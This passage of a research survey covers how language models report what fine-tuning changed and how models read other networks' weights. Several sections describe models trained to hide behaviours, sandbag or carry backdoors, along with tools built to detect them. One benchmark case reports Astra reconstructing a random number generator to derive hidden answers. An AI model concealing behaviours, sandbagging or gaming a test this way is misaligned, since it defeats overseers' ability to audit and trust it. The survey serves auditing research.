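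In principle, one could insert weights into a prompt in the same way as activations. In the original transformer, the outgoing weights of each hidden unit form a vector of 512 numbers, the same length as the residual stream, and represent what the unit adds to it. A trained model might be able to describe that vector in words, but it would also need the incoming weights to describe when the unit is active. A large model has millions of such units. Li and colleagues also report that, in early experiments, their explainers struggled with features from outside the residual stream. Even if the method worked, someone would have to choose the weights, split them into vectors and insert them into the prompt, because the model can't look them up itself.

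## Reports on what fine-tuning changed

Nobody knows what most of a language model's weights do, so nobody can check whether a model describes them correctly. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because researchers choose what to teach the model, such as a preference for risky bets, and train it until its behaviour changes. Whatever the model learned must be in the weight difference, which is the new weights minus the old ones. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* that it is much easier to build two models with a known difference than to discover an unknown difference, so researchers can produce as many test cases as they need.

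As in Atkinson and colleagues' experiment with fictional characters, the training examples demonstrate the behaviour without describing it, and researchers check what the model actually learned.

### Describing a learned tendency

Some models can describe what they learned without being trained to. Betley and colleagues showed this in 2025, and Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of their experiments in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. In each experiment, a model learns one behavior, which is either to prefer a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller guaranteed one, to write insecure code, or to steer a user into saying a secret word, such as "ring", without using the word itself. The researchers then ask the model whether it prefers risk or safety, how secure its code is, or which word it wants the user to say.

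The models' answers matched their training 100% of the time for risk, 85% for code, and 66% and 56% for two secret words. These models had learned the behaviour through a rank-1 adapter on a single matrix, in whichever layer worked best. A much larger adapter covering every layer did about as well on risk and code and somewhat better on the secret words.

A rank-1 adapter is a column of numbers, b, multiplied by a row, a. For an input x, it adds (a·x)b to the matrix's output. If a is (1, 2) and b is (3, 1), the input (2, 1) adds 4 × (3, 1) = (12, 4), and the input (1, 1) adds (9, 3). The amount depends on the input, but the direction is always that of b. The adapter therefore acts much like a steering vector, a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. When Bozoukov and colleagues replaced the adapters with steering vectors, the models described themselves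 correctly about as often as before.

Lindsey discusses an earlier result of this kind, which Wang and colleagues found for the risky bets. He thinks it suggests that models know their tendencies partly through a mechanism like the one that lets them notice injected concepts. But causal bypassing could also explain it. A vector that represents risk might make the model both choose the risky bet and answer "risk" when asked about itself, without the model detecting anything about its own tendencies.

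The vectors for risk and for insecure code pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and using one in the other's test produced the expected self-description at most 22% of the time. Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that this kind of self-awareness is specific to each subject. Their result doesn't settle whether the model detects its tendency, because even a model that did would have no reason to call its code insecure when steered toward risk. It might help to ask the steered model what its user prefers. If it also describes the user as fond of risk, it probably isn't reporting on itself.

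### Reporting decision weights

A model may be able to guess a one-word tendency, so Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked for numbers in *Self-Interpretability*. Atkinson and colleagues later used their method with Gregor Samsa's washing machines. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 5,000 choices by 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing between two flats. Each character's choices followed a formula with five random weights between −100 and 100. These decision weights measure how much the character cares about each attribute and are not weights in the network.

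With only two attributes, Macbeth might give ceiling height a weight of 60 and floor area a weight of −20. A flat that scores 0.5 for height and 1 for area is worth 30 − 20 = 10 to him. One that scores 0.3 and 0.2 is worth 18 − 4 = 14, so he chooses the second.

After training, Plunkett and colleagues had each model make 5,000 new choices and used logistic regression to estimate its decision weights from them. The estimates were close to the formulas (correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the smaller model). The weights the models reported in separate conversations correlated with these estimates at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model, so GPT-4o's reports accounted for about 29% of the variation. The original models' reports correlated with the same estimates at only 0.10 and −0.01, so the fine-tuned models weren't just guessing what people usually want in a flat.

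The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters. This raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised the correlations for preferences that nobody had taught the models, such as Jean Valjean's taste in cereal, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The highest correlation observed in people on such tasks is about 0.80.

But Plunkett and colleagues estimated the decision weights from the model's choices alone, so its reports contain nothing that its behaviour doesn't also reveal. The model reported the weights without seeing its choices, while the regression used 50 choices per character. To test whether the model has an advantage in reporting its own decision weights, one could fine-tune a second model on the same examples and ask it to report the first model's. The original models are a weaker control because they never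 saw the examples.

Plunkett and colleagues also say that their models may not be introspecting. Fine-tuning may have taught them to choose in a certain way and, as a side effect, to give a matching description. The description would then be accurate, but the process behind the choices wouldn't have caused it, so it wouldn't count as introspection even under Comșa and Shanahan's lightweight definition. Guo and colleagues found that a model's predictions can follow later changes in its behaviour, which is some evidence against this explanation, though they studied a different task.

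### One adapter for thousands of models

Diff Interpretation Tuning, Goel and colleagues' method, trains models to report what fine-tuning changed. In the first test, the change is an enthusiasm for some topic, such as the NBA, that the model shows only if a message begins with a secret code. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a topic and have another language model answer 270 questions as a fan of it.
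2. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on these answers with a rank-1 adapter, so that it brings up the topic after the right code and otherwise answers as before. Do this for thousands of topics, each with its own code.
3. Train one more adapter, the interpreter. Attach it to each fine-tuned model in turn, ask "What topic were you trained on?" and adjust only the interpreter to make the right answer more probable.
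4. Attach the interpreter to a fine-tuned model it hasn't been trained on and ask the same question.

The researchers used 4,660 fine-tuned models for training and 100 for testing. Each fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, cost less than two cents in computing time. Another language model scored the answers from 1 (unrelated topic) to 5 (practically the same topic).

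| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the fine-tuned model directly | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| Guess from its answers to 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| The same, with the secret code before each question | 4.73 | 4.62 |
| Diff Interpretation Tuning | 4.76 | 4.82 |

Without the code, the interpreter did about as well as an outsider did with it. GPT-5.1, working as an agent that could question both the original and fine-tuned models, usually failed to find the topic without the code, even when it could send Qwen3-4B 100 messages.

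The method also worked on larger adapters and with an invisible character in place of the code. When the researchers fine-tuned all of a model's weights directly, the score was still 4.58 with Gemma3-4B but only 2.75 with Qwen3-4B.

In a second test, the models had learned about a news event from 100 invented stories, none of which contained the headline. A new interpreter had to produce the headline, and it scored 4.22 with Qwen and 4.56 with Gemma. A simpler method, in which the fine-tuned model wrote a story and another model summarised it, scored 3.65 and 4.11. The scoring was fairly generous. One headline was about a dragon boat race that had thrilled crowds in Vancouver, and the interpreter's version got full marks even though it added a figure of 10,000 spectators.

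Each interpreter was almost useless on the other's test. The topic interpreter scored 1.25 on headlines with Qwen, and the headline interpreter scored 1.22 on topics. Goel and colleagues blame the narrow range of the interpreters' training data.

An interpreter trained to report the first three digits of the secret code instead of the topic failed on all 100 test models for each of the five original models the researchers tried. They suspect that working out what a detector detects is harder than finding out what the model does once the detector responds. But there are only 1,000 possible codes, so an outsider who knew their format could try them all.

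### Why the code stays hidden

Goel and colleagues leave open whether their method mainly interprets weights or activations. They apply the weight difference to the model instead of giving it to the interpreter as data, because a model can already use weights in this way and they don't need a separate program to encode the weights.

*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the weights of a fine-tuned model as θ₀ + τ, the original weights plus the change from fine-tuning. The interpreter adds a third term. Suppose a layer has a single weight of 2, fine-tuning adds 0.5 and the interpreter adds 1. For an input of 4, the layer outputs (2 + 0.5 + 1) × 4 = 14, and the interpreter contributes 4 of this regardless of what fine-tuning changed. The next layer's input is then 14 instead of the 12 it would have been without fine-tuning, so the interpreter's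 contribution there depends on fine-tuning, but only through the changed activations. The weight change of 0.5 is never itself an input.

This may also explain why an interpreter can find the topic but not the code. In a rank-1 weight difference, the row a determines which inputs matter, and the column b determines what the layer adds. With the earlier values, a = (1, 2) and b = (3, 1), an input of (2, −1) adds nothing, because 2 − 2 = 0. If the secret code is missing but the match isn't exactly zero, as with (2, −0.9), the layer adds 0.2 × (3, 1) = (0.6, 0.2). This small addition points in the direction of b, which a later layer could learn to recognise. The row a affects the output only through the single number 0.2. In a real model, the difference is spread over many layers, so this is at most part of the explanation.

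Someone with the file could read the values of *a* directly, though they would still have to work out which text it responds to. Diff Interpretation Tuning instead trains the model to describe what the weights do to its activations while it answers the question, so the model doesn't inspect the weights themselves.

### Introspection adapters

In April 2026, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues extended this method in *Introspection Adapters*. They mostly used Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than Goel and colleagues used, and taught its copies a much wider range of behaviours. One copy refers to tidal pools whatever the subject, another always chooses the cheapest home, and a third adds mistakes when someone asks it to correct spelling. They trained the main adapter on about 600 fine-tuned copies in six categories. They removed explicit mentions of the behaviours from some of the training data so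 that the adapter couldn't rely on them.

The researchers trained the adapter in two stages. In the first, it learned to make each copy describe its own behaviour in reply to questions such as "Are there unique behaviors you display only on specific prompts?" In the second, it produced descriptions for copies left out of the first stage, and another model scored the descriptions from 1 to 10. The researchers then used direct preference optimization to train the adapter to prefer descriptions that scored at least 7 over ones that scored at least 2 points lower. They did this to discourage plausible but made-up descriptions, and it improved the results.

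The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with concerning behaviours such as flattering users or secretly promoting a country's interests. Its developers had trained the models not to admit these behaviours. Some had learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents. An AI investigator could talk to each model and use one additional tool before making ten guesses about the model's behaviour. It found the right behaviour 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with Activation Oracles.

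With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 models described their behaviour correctly at least once. Shenoy and colleagues warn that such figures do not account for false descriptions. An investigator can check each description by testing the model, so even an unreliable tool can provide useful leads.

The adapter also worked on models unlike any it had trained on. It often detected covert fine-tuning that had removed a model's safeguards, but did not describe how the change had been concealed. A copy of Marks and colleagues' model with the hidden goal revealed 16 of 52 implanted behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it, but never mentioned the goal itself.

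Larger models benefited more from the adapter. In the Qwen3 family, the rate at which models correctly described new behaviours of familiar kinds rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without the adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size. Training on a greater variety of behaviours also helped, but the 14-billion-parameter model levelled off at about 10% on AuditBench.

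### Is the ability already there?

Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter elicits an ability the model already has. Their best evidence comes from much smaller adapters, tested on Qwen3-14B. A rank-1 adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. A single fixed vector, added in one layer, made correct descriptions 2.38 times as frequent as without an adapter.

The fixed vector is the same for every fine-tuned model, so it can't contain information about what a particular model learned. It can only make the model more likely or better able to report information that the rest of its computation already provides. Similarly, the part of Pepper and colleagues' adapter that was the same for every feature mainly set the format of the answer.

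In another experiment, the behaviour was already present in the model from which the researchers made all their training copies, so it wasn't part of any weight difference and the adapter had never learned to report it. The models still described it in 8% to 10% of answers, compared with 22% to 26% when fine-tuning added the same behaviours later and 0% without the adapter. So the adapter can bring out descriptions of behaviour that fine-tuning didn't change, which a method that only reads weight differences could not do, but the lower rate suggests that recent changes are easier to report.

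A follow-up experiment in August 2026 left out the adapter and steered the Llama model with a vector for the role of a spy. The vector came from prompts unrelated to the implanted behaviours, yet the steered models described those behaviours about as often as models with the adapter did. This fits the idea that the ability is already there and that a change of role can be enough to bring it out. But the experiment was small and didn't include AuditBench. It is also hard to tell a description of a behaviour from the behaviour itself. One model had learned to present every explanation as a circular journey. When steered and asked what was unusual about its answers, it wrote that its conversations feel like a journey and come full circle. This describes the habit well, but it could also be just another example of it.

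### False reports

Introspection adapters often describe behaviours that a model doesn't have. When Shenoy and colleagues attached one to the original Llama model, the output frequently described behaviours from the adapter's training set. This is a serious problem for the method because a model fine-tuned for ordinary purposes may have no unusual behaviours to find.

The UK AI Security Institute trained two models to sandbag, which means doing badly on purpose, and ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With an introspection adapter, 33.0% of the two models' answers claimed some kind of sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of the answers from AuditBench models that don't sandbag. One such claim therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging. The claims were also wrong in their details, typically mentioning a password that would restore the model's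 performance, as in the adapter's training examples. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless Llama models for comparison, and they acknowledge that the adapter may have picked up on something else the sandbagging models had in common.

The August experiment also showed that a model with the adapter is easy to lead into false reports. When the researchers began its answer with misleading words, it almost always continued with a false description. Even a neutral opening led the original model to claim a behaviour it didn't have. But models without the adapter did the same, so this is a weakness of the underlying language model that the adapter doesn't remove.

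### Imprint Reader

*Imprint Reader* (Chen, Lin and Shao, September 2026) introduced a reader for weight differences that is designed to prevent such inventions from the start. The researchers made the Reader by retraining all the weights of Qwen3-14B instead of training a small adapter. They first train temporary copies of the original model, each on one new fact or behaviour, and save the resulting weight differences. They then add a saved difference to the Reader's weights, ask it something like "summarize the knowledge change you just experienced", train it to give the right answer, and remove the difference. The question never contains a hint about the subject of the change.

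In a quarter of the training cases, the added difference is zero or random noise, and the correct answer is that the model has learned nothing. The researchers also discarded any fact the original model already knew or the temporary copy had failed to learn, so a wrong answer about a fact can't be due to a failure to teach it.

On new weight differences, Chen and colleagues counted a success if at least one of 100 attempts was right, but the Reader still succeeded for only 2% of facts and 16% of behaviours. Goel and colleagues' interpreters did far better at a narrower task, where the answers were either all topics or all headlines. A fact could be about anything, while a behaviour may be easier to guess by chance in 100 attempts.

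Swapping the weight differences gives better evidence that the Reader detects something. The Reader assigned the correct description a higher probability when given the matching weight difference than when given one from another item of the same type. The average gap in log probability was 0.1255 per token, which would make a 20-token description about 12 times as probable. The Reader's output therefore depends on the particular weight difference, though usually not enough for it to generate the correct description on its own.

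Chen and colleagues also used the Reader to edit the original model. They calculated which changes to the Reader's weights would make it more likely to produce a given description, such as having learned to refuse harmful requests. They then used the result to choose which rows of the original model's weights to set to zero. Removing 0.5% of the eligible rows this way raised the refusal rate from 57.9% to 64.1%, and choosing rows for the opposite description lowered it to 55.4%. The same calculation on the original model, without the Reader's training, didn't separate raising refusals from lowering them. In another experiment, they used a description of good working habits to change weights instead of removing them. This raised the score on a test of using software tools from 41.69% to 44.60%, while putting the description in the prompt raised it to 42.75%.

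These edits show that the Reader's training linked descriptions to directions in weight space. But an algorithm calculated those directions, and the Reader didn't choose or explain them. Like the adapters, the Reader describes a weight difference while running with that difference added to its own weights. It never receives the numbers as input, so its answers come from what the weights do to its activations.

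### Reading the numbers themselves

*W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) treats the weights as data. It describes a program that takes the two matrices of a LoRA adapter and predicts what the adapter is for or how well it performs, without running the language model the adapter belongs to.

Different adapter weights can also do the same thing, because an adapter's effect depends only on the product of its two matrices. If each matrix were a single number, 3 and 4 would have the same product as 6 and 2, as would infinitely many other pairs. A program trained on the raw matrices might learn details of a particular pair that don't affect what the adapter does. Han and colleagues therefore convert each adapter to a standard form that is the same for all equivalent pairs, then give this form to a small transformer. The transformer did well on collections of adapters for both language and image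 models.

This shows that a trained program can get information about behaviour from weights alone. But the program is a separate network built for the purpose, and it sorts adapters or predicts their scores instead of describing them in sentences. *Weight Oracles* combines the two approaches by training a language model to take another network's weights as input and answer questions about them.

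## Giving a language model the raw weights of another network

A general-purpose language model can also try to read another network's weights without any training for the task. In early November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of several networks and asked it in plain English what the networks did, how to repair them, or which weights a new network should have (*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*). They found Astra much better at this than they would expect people or conventional algorithms to be. Critics replied within days, and other researchers repeated much of the study before the end of the month.

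### Naming a game from the weights

One test used four small networks that play simple versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. They had learned by trial and error, through a standard training algorithm called PPO. Takehi and colleagues put a network's 17,253 weights into the prompt and asked Astra which game it played, without suggesting any candidates. Astra had no tools, so it couldn't run code. It had one attempt at each network and named all four games correctly.

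*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* notes that the prompt did tell Astra what each input channel represented: the agent, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles or the previous frame. The networks receive these five numbers for every square of a 10 by 10 grid, making 500 inputs, each with a weight to each of 32 hidden units. About 16,000 of the weights therefore belong to an input whose meaning the prompt gave.

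Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, showed how much this reveals. He scored each input by squaring its weights, adding the squares and taking the square root. An input with weights of 3 and 4 would score √(9 + 16) = 5, while an input with weights near zero hardly affects the network and would score close to zero. He then drew the scores on the grid. For Breakout, the high scores for the agent form a horizontal line along the bottom, where the paddle moves. For Pac-Man, the scores for the moving objects trace the maze. Goedecke thinks a person could recognise at least three of the four games from these pictures, though one reader of his article disagreed.

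In the earlier example of the football league and the café, you couldn't tell from the weights what the inputs stood for. Here the prompt included that information, so Astra could find the paddle without working out how the network computes where to move it. Astra could do the arithmetic without running any code, which Goedecke calls neat but not all that impressive.

Astra also examined three small image generators and correctly identified that one draws circles, one squares and one triangles. It drew all three shapes as outlines, although the networks produce filled ones. Maier notes in *Weight-Space Programming* (2026) that the last layer of these networks connects hidden units to pixels, so its weights already look rather like pictures.

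Three other subjects were language models with 7.2 million weights each, too many to print in a prompt, so Astra analysed them with Python. Takehi and colleagues had removed the layers that connect the models to actual characters. Astra still correctly named the training language (English, Japanese in Latin letters, or Python code) in all six attempts, though it was only 48% to 62% confident in its choice among the three. It also identified exactly the right copying heads. An attention component has several heads that work in parallel. A copying head finds an earlier occurrence of the current character and predicts that the character that followed it then will come next.

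Maier considers the copying heads the strongest part of this test, because the researchers had measured them by running the models. But he adds that Astra used a method that human researchers had already published. In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, Honnibal (2026) objects that the study's summary makes it hard to tell which results came from looking at raw numbers and which from writing programs.

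### Falling back on familiar answers

A correct answer is weak evidence that a model read the weights if it could have guessed the answer from the prompt. Kundu therefore repeated the study with Claude Opus 5.5 on mostly new networks, ran most tests three to five times per network, and wrote the grading rules before each experiment. The reading tests included ten untrained networks, whose weights were still random. A model relying only on the prompt would have named a task for these networks too. Claude recognised all ten as untrained, often because the weights had exactly the spread that standard software gives them before training.

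Kundu's game-playing networks read the 128 bytes of an Atari console's memory instead of a labelled grid. They all had the same inputs and 18 actions, so their shape revealed only that they played Atari games. Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. It identified Pong and Freeway every time and Breakout four times out of five, but never Ms. Pac-Man.

For Pong and Breakout, Claude found the bytes with the largest weights, then identified what they store by recalling published lists. In Breakout, byte 99 holds the ball's horizontal position. Kundu counts the first step as reading weights and the second as recall. Claude recalled no list that fitted the Ms. Pac-Man network, which it most often guessed was Breakout.

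In another test, Kundu added unused inputs and outputs to four networks for simple control problems, so that all of them had the same shape. That shape, eight inputs and four outputs, happened to match a well-known problem called LunarLander, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. Kundu tried again with ten inputs and five outputs, but this also matched a benchmark, and Claude named that benchmark in 21 of 28 attempts.

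Those 21 answers were all wrong, and none mentioned unused inputs. The other seven all mentioned them and were right. An unused input is always zero, so its weights can't affect the error, and training leaves them at their random starting values. In one attempt, Claude used this to work out that six inputs were in use and correctly named Acrobot, a problem with six inputs. The weights contained this evidence in every attempt, but Claude usually chose an answer based on the familiar shape before finding it.

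It also answered "English" in all 15 runs on language models, although only five of those runs used an English model. Its own analysis had suggested that the Python model used 75 to 100 different characters and the other two used 26 to 38. It answered that the network produced handwritten digits in 11 of the 21 runs on image generators, including every run on the generator that draws circles.

Claude was much better at finding structure. Its answers included the right copying head in all 15 runs, using calculations on the weights that the prompt hadn't suggested. Reordering the networks' hidden units made little difference, which isn't surprising, since Claude mostly looks at one input or output at a time and reordering doesn't change which weights belong to each one. Kundu concludes that Claude can read structure it recognises but mostly can't infer what data a network learned from.

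### Moving the class names

Ahmed devised a test that separates these two abilities, using image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. Claude Opus 5.5 received every weight as text and had no tools. The prompt described the inputs as red, green and blue but did not name the dataset or the classes.

One network had been trained on CIFAR-10, a famous collection of small photographs in ten classes. By convention, the classes are numbered 0 to 9 in alphabetical order: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, so the vehicles are outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9. Claude identified the dataset as CIFAR-10 with 90% confidence.

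The weights contained evidence for this. Each of the 100 units in the last hidden layer has one weight to each of the ten outputs. In seven units, the weights to the four vehicle outputs (0, 1, 8 and 9) have one sign and the weights to the six animal outputs have the opposite sign, so the unit raises the scores of all the vehicles and lowers those of all the animals, or the reverse. Ten signs can form 1,024 patterns, and no other pattern occurred in more than three units.

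Ahmed then reordered the outputs, putting the vehicle classes at 2, 4, 5 and 7. This changed only which output corresponds to which class, and the network's accuracy stayed at 82%.

| Output | Class in the usual order | Class in the reordered network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | bird | airplane |
| 4 | deer | automobile |
| 5 | dog | ship |
| 7 | horse | truck |

Claude correctly found that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 belong together, but it decided that the groups matched the usual class order and took the vehicles for animals. All nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. For example, it read automobile and truck as deer and horse. It noticed that "cat" and "dog" seemed to work against each other, which makes sense because output 5 was now a ship. It counted this as evidence against CIFAR-10, but it was still 72% confident in CIFAR-10 and never considered that someone might have changed the order.

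The weights don't record which class each output stands for. The numbering is a convention among people who use the dataset, and Claude filled it in from memory, so the names are right only if the network follows that convention. In another session, Claude described this limit, saying that the weights showed which outputs form pairs but that it relied on the standard order to tell the cat from the dog.

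However, the class names aren't as inaccessible as those in the café example. The inputs are pixel colours, so the weights determine which pictures raise output 4. A reader who traced the computation back to the pixels would find that pictures of cars raise it, and could name the output without the convention. Claude reported that it hadn't done this. In the sessions Ahmed quotes, it read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the middle ones.

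Ahmed ran the reordering test only once, and it may be impossible for any reader to trace 125,000 weights in a single reply without a calculator. But Claude made the same kind of mistake with other networks. One classified satellite images into six types of land with 99.57% accuracy. Claude correctly found a feature for dark green that favoured output 4, which stood for trees. It then concluded that the network had learned to classify CIFAR-10's animals and that output 4 was "frog".

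Some of its other deductions were excellent. Ahmed had stopped training certain networks after three steps, and Claude inferred roughly that number. These networks keep a running record of how much the activations in a layer vary. In standard software, the record starts at 1, and each step keeps 90% of the old value and adds 10% of the new measurement. After three steps, 0.9³ = 0.729 of the starting value is left, and many of the recorded values were close to that. Claude could infer the number of steps from the weights because it knew the software's defaults, just as it "knew" the order of the classes.

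### Which model flatters the user?

A language model's answers don't always reveal its bad habits, so it would be useful to find them in its weights. Takehi and colleagues tried this with pairs of fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model. One version in each pair was sycophantic, so it agreed with whatever answer the user suggested. Astra failed in all four attempts to identify that version from the weights alone. When it could also see which words each model attends to in prompts that Astra had written, it chose correctly in three of three pairs. Maier notes that guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

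In Kundu's version, Claude identified the sycophantic model from the weights alone in six of six runs. However, Kundu's prompt included the vocabulary and the table that turns tokens into vectors, so Claude could calculate what an attention head does with a particular word. Takehi and colleagues don't say whether Astra had them.

Suppose the token "B" has the vector e = (1, 2) and the head's weights turn this into (2, 4). Gemma uses the same table of token vectors for input and output, so the head raises the score of "B" by about 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10 and tends to repeat the letter. A head that turned e into (2, −1) would add 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0. Claude compared how strongly each head copies answer labels such as "A" or "3". In one model of each pair, the late heads copied them much more strongly. Claude reasoned that a model trained to agree with the user has to repeat the letter the user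 suggested.

This is a good use of weights, and it worked without running either model, but the task suited the method. About half of the training examples were multiple-choice questions, in which the sycophantic model only had to copy a label. The honest models did no better than chance on these questions. A model that flatters people about their poems might not have heads that copy letters. Kundu also had only three pairs, and Claude named the same head in both attempts on each pair, so the result is closer to three correct choices than six. Nobody tested whether removing the heads Claude named would make the models less sycophantic.

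### Editing and writing without much reading

Astra also edited a language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. By changing 0.016% of the weights, it raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%. It had Python and a budget of 50 practice runs. The original model repeated itself until it reached its length limit in 93% of its answers, and the edit reduced this to 33%. So Astra removed a fault that had hidden the model's ability, and didn't teach it any maths. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself like this, Astra found no edit that helped.

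Claude reached 58.1% in Kundu's replication with a different edit. Astra had removed a direction that two middle layers write to the residual stream, whereas Claude changed the model's output. Claude's edit made the model less likely to write "Wait" and more likely to end its reasoning. It also scaled down all the output scores, which has much the same effect as raising the temperature and alone accounted for about a third of the improvement. Two different edits can therefore fix the same fault, which is another reason not to treat a successful edit as proof that the editor understood the original computation. Goedecke adds that a competent researcher would have found Astra's edit in much the same way.

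Writing a network from scratch requires even less reading. Astra wrote a Breakout network that scored 517 points, compared with 25 for one trained with PPO for 500 million steps. Its method was to design a program, such as one that predicts where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, and translate it into weights. Maier accepts this as a real ability but not as evidence that Astra understands weights produced by training. He would also have liked a comparison with the same strategy written in ordinary code. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) provides some evidence on this, finding that models became able to program a game strategy in code before they could express it in weights.

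### Having the weights and being able to compute with them

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to read tiny transformers with about 2,000 weights each. They used a small trained layer to turn each row of a weight matrix into a vector that the model could take in like a token, instead of printing the weights as text. Each vector also had a tag for the matrix it came from. The model saw a different transformer at every training step, so it couldn't memorise any of them.

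Kabra and colleagues first wanted the model to predict what a transformer would output for a given input. When the model was learning to multiply a vector by a set of weights, its accuracy stayed at chance level for about 2,000 steps, then jumped from 10% to 92%. But when it had to work through a whole feedforward block at once, its accuracy stalled at 45%.

The model could score about 45% without using the layer's weights because the residual stream carries the block's input, h, into its output. A classifier that used only h would score 45.1%, and the model had learned this shortcut. Without that comparison, 45% on a task with ten possible answers might have looked like partial success at reading weights.

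Kabra and colleagues then split the work into steps. The model did one multiplication by a weight matrix at a time, five for each run of the small transformer, and ordinary code did everything in between. Accuracy on new transformers rose to 99%. The model had already had access to the weights, but it couldn't chain the operations together in a single forward pass. Liu and Yang (2026) make the same distinction in the title of *Computation, not weight access*, their study of language models as auditors of clinical prediction networks.

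This may explain part of the difference between Claude's results. Ahmed gave Claude all the weights, but it could calculate only in words, and it skipped most of the middle layers. In Kundu's experiments, Claude had Python, multiplied whole matrices and found the copying heads every time. But computation doesn't supply missing labels, since Claude also had Python when it called every language model English.

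Kabra and colleagues then trained a model to answer questions about a small transformer, such as whether it has dead neurons. They wanted to know whether the model could detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. The training set contained ten kinds of harmless abnormality and no backdoors. For each new transformer, they asked the model 13 questions and combined the answers into one score for how abnormal the transformer seemed.

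This score separated clean transformers from those with backdoors that work through attention, with an AUROC of 0.93. The AUROC was 0.81 on a mixture of four kinds of backdoor, including faint ones and ones designed to look normal to statistical detectors. The best simple statistic was slightly better on the most obvious kind (0.93 against 0.89) but fell below chance on the faint kind, where the oracle still scored 0.77. This consistency is useful because an auditor doesn't usually know what kind of backdoor to expect.

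The false alarms would be a problem in practice. At the setting that catches 94% of the attention backdoors, the oracle also flags 20% of clean transformers. If one model in a hundred had a backdoor, only about one in 22 flagged models would have one. The oracle's answers also describe general signs of abnormality, not the trigger or what it makes the transformer do.

Learning to run transformers didn't help a model diagnose them. When Kabra and colleagues initialized the second model from the one that could simulate transformers, its AUROC on the mixture was 0.73 instead of 0.81. The questions were mostly about statistics of the weights, which a model can estimate without following the computation.

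### When the weights settle the answer

*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) tested Astra on a much wider range of problems. Its benchmark, WEBench, has 210 tasks, such as repairing a damaged network, merging two networks or finding the largest output a network can produce. Most tasks come with several networks, which gives 1,461 scored cases. Astra could write programs to analyse the weights and run a network up to 50 times, but it couldn't train anything. It passed 83% of the cases.

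| What determines the correct answer | Passed |
|---|---|
| The weights and the task description alone | 448 of 448 |
| The weights and a stated statistical model | 256 of 271 |
| The network's behaviour on real data that Astra doesn't have | 514 of 742 |

One task in the top row used networks of about 20 units that contain six counters. Astra had to say after how many steps each output would start to repeat. The answer can exceed ten trillion, but one run shows only 1,024 steps. Astra instead read the length of each counter's cycle from the weights and worked out when the cycles coincide. For example, if one counter restarts every 4 steps and another every 9, both return to the start together after 36. Astra passed all 20 cases without running the networks.

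This is much stronger evidence of reading than naming a famous dataset. The networks were new, and in some tasks the researchers had shuffled and rescaled the units to hide the design. Astra also did well with unusual kinds of unit, so it wasn't relying only on familiar architectures. However, many of the networks it read perfectly were generated by a program instead of trained, and such networks have a design that a reader can recover. Of Astra's 243 failures, 241 involved weights learned from data.

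Even learned weights can contain facts about the data. In one task, Astra had to adapt a classifier of dog and cat breeds to photographs with some colour values missing, without seeing any photographs. The network had stored how much the output of each of its 96 filters varied during training. Astra used these numbers to work out how the colours of neighbouring pixels are related, then had the network estimate the missing values from the others. It passed 49 of 50 cases.

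Astra did badly on a task much like Ahmed's. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani shuffled the outputs of a classifier for 12 breeds and asked Astra to name them. With three names supplied or none, it passed only 2 of 12 cases. It matched breeds to outputs by how similar the outputs' weights were, so confusing two lookalike breeds was enough to fail a case.

Astra passed an early version of this task four times out of five. Training had left some weights at their random starting values, and Astra used these to reconstruct the random number generator and derive the hidden answers. A model can therefore get the right answer from the weights without understanding what the network does. After the researchers closed this loophole, Astra passed none of five.

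Other failures came from plausible assumptions that Astra didn't check. In one task, it had to combine pairs of similar breeds into single classes by rewriting the last layer of a classifier. Astra averaged each pair's weights, or used a blend close to the average, and failed all ten cases. Suppose the weights are (4, 0) for one breed and (0, 4) for the other, and a photograph of the first breed produces the activations (1, 0). The first breed originally scores 4, but the averaged weights, (2, 2), score only 2, so an unrelated breed with a score of 3 would win. Taking the larger weight in each position gives (4, 4), which keeps the score at 4. This rule works because the activations entering the layer are never negative. When the researchers told Astra that the activations are never negative, it found the rule itself and passed eight cases.

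Running the network might have exposed such mistakes. When the answer depended on unseen data, Astra failed 41% of the time if it never ran a network and 20% if it did. The tasks differed between the two groups, so this doesn't prove that running the network helped. The overall pass rate was 83%, but this excludes 149 failures for which no one has demonstrated a solution within the rules. Including them would lower the rate to 76%.

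### Newer models

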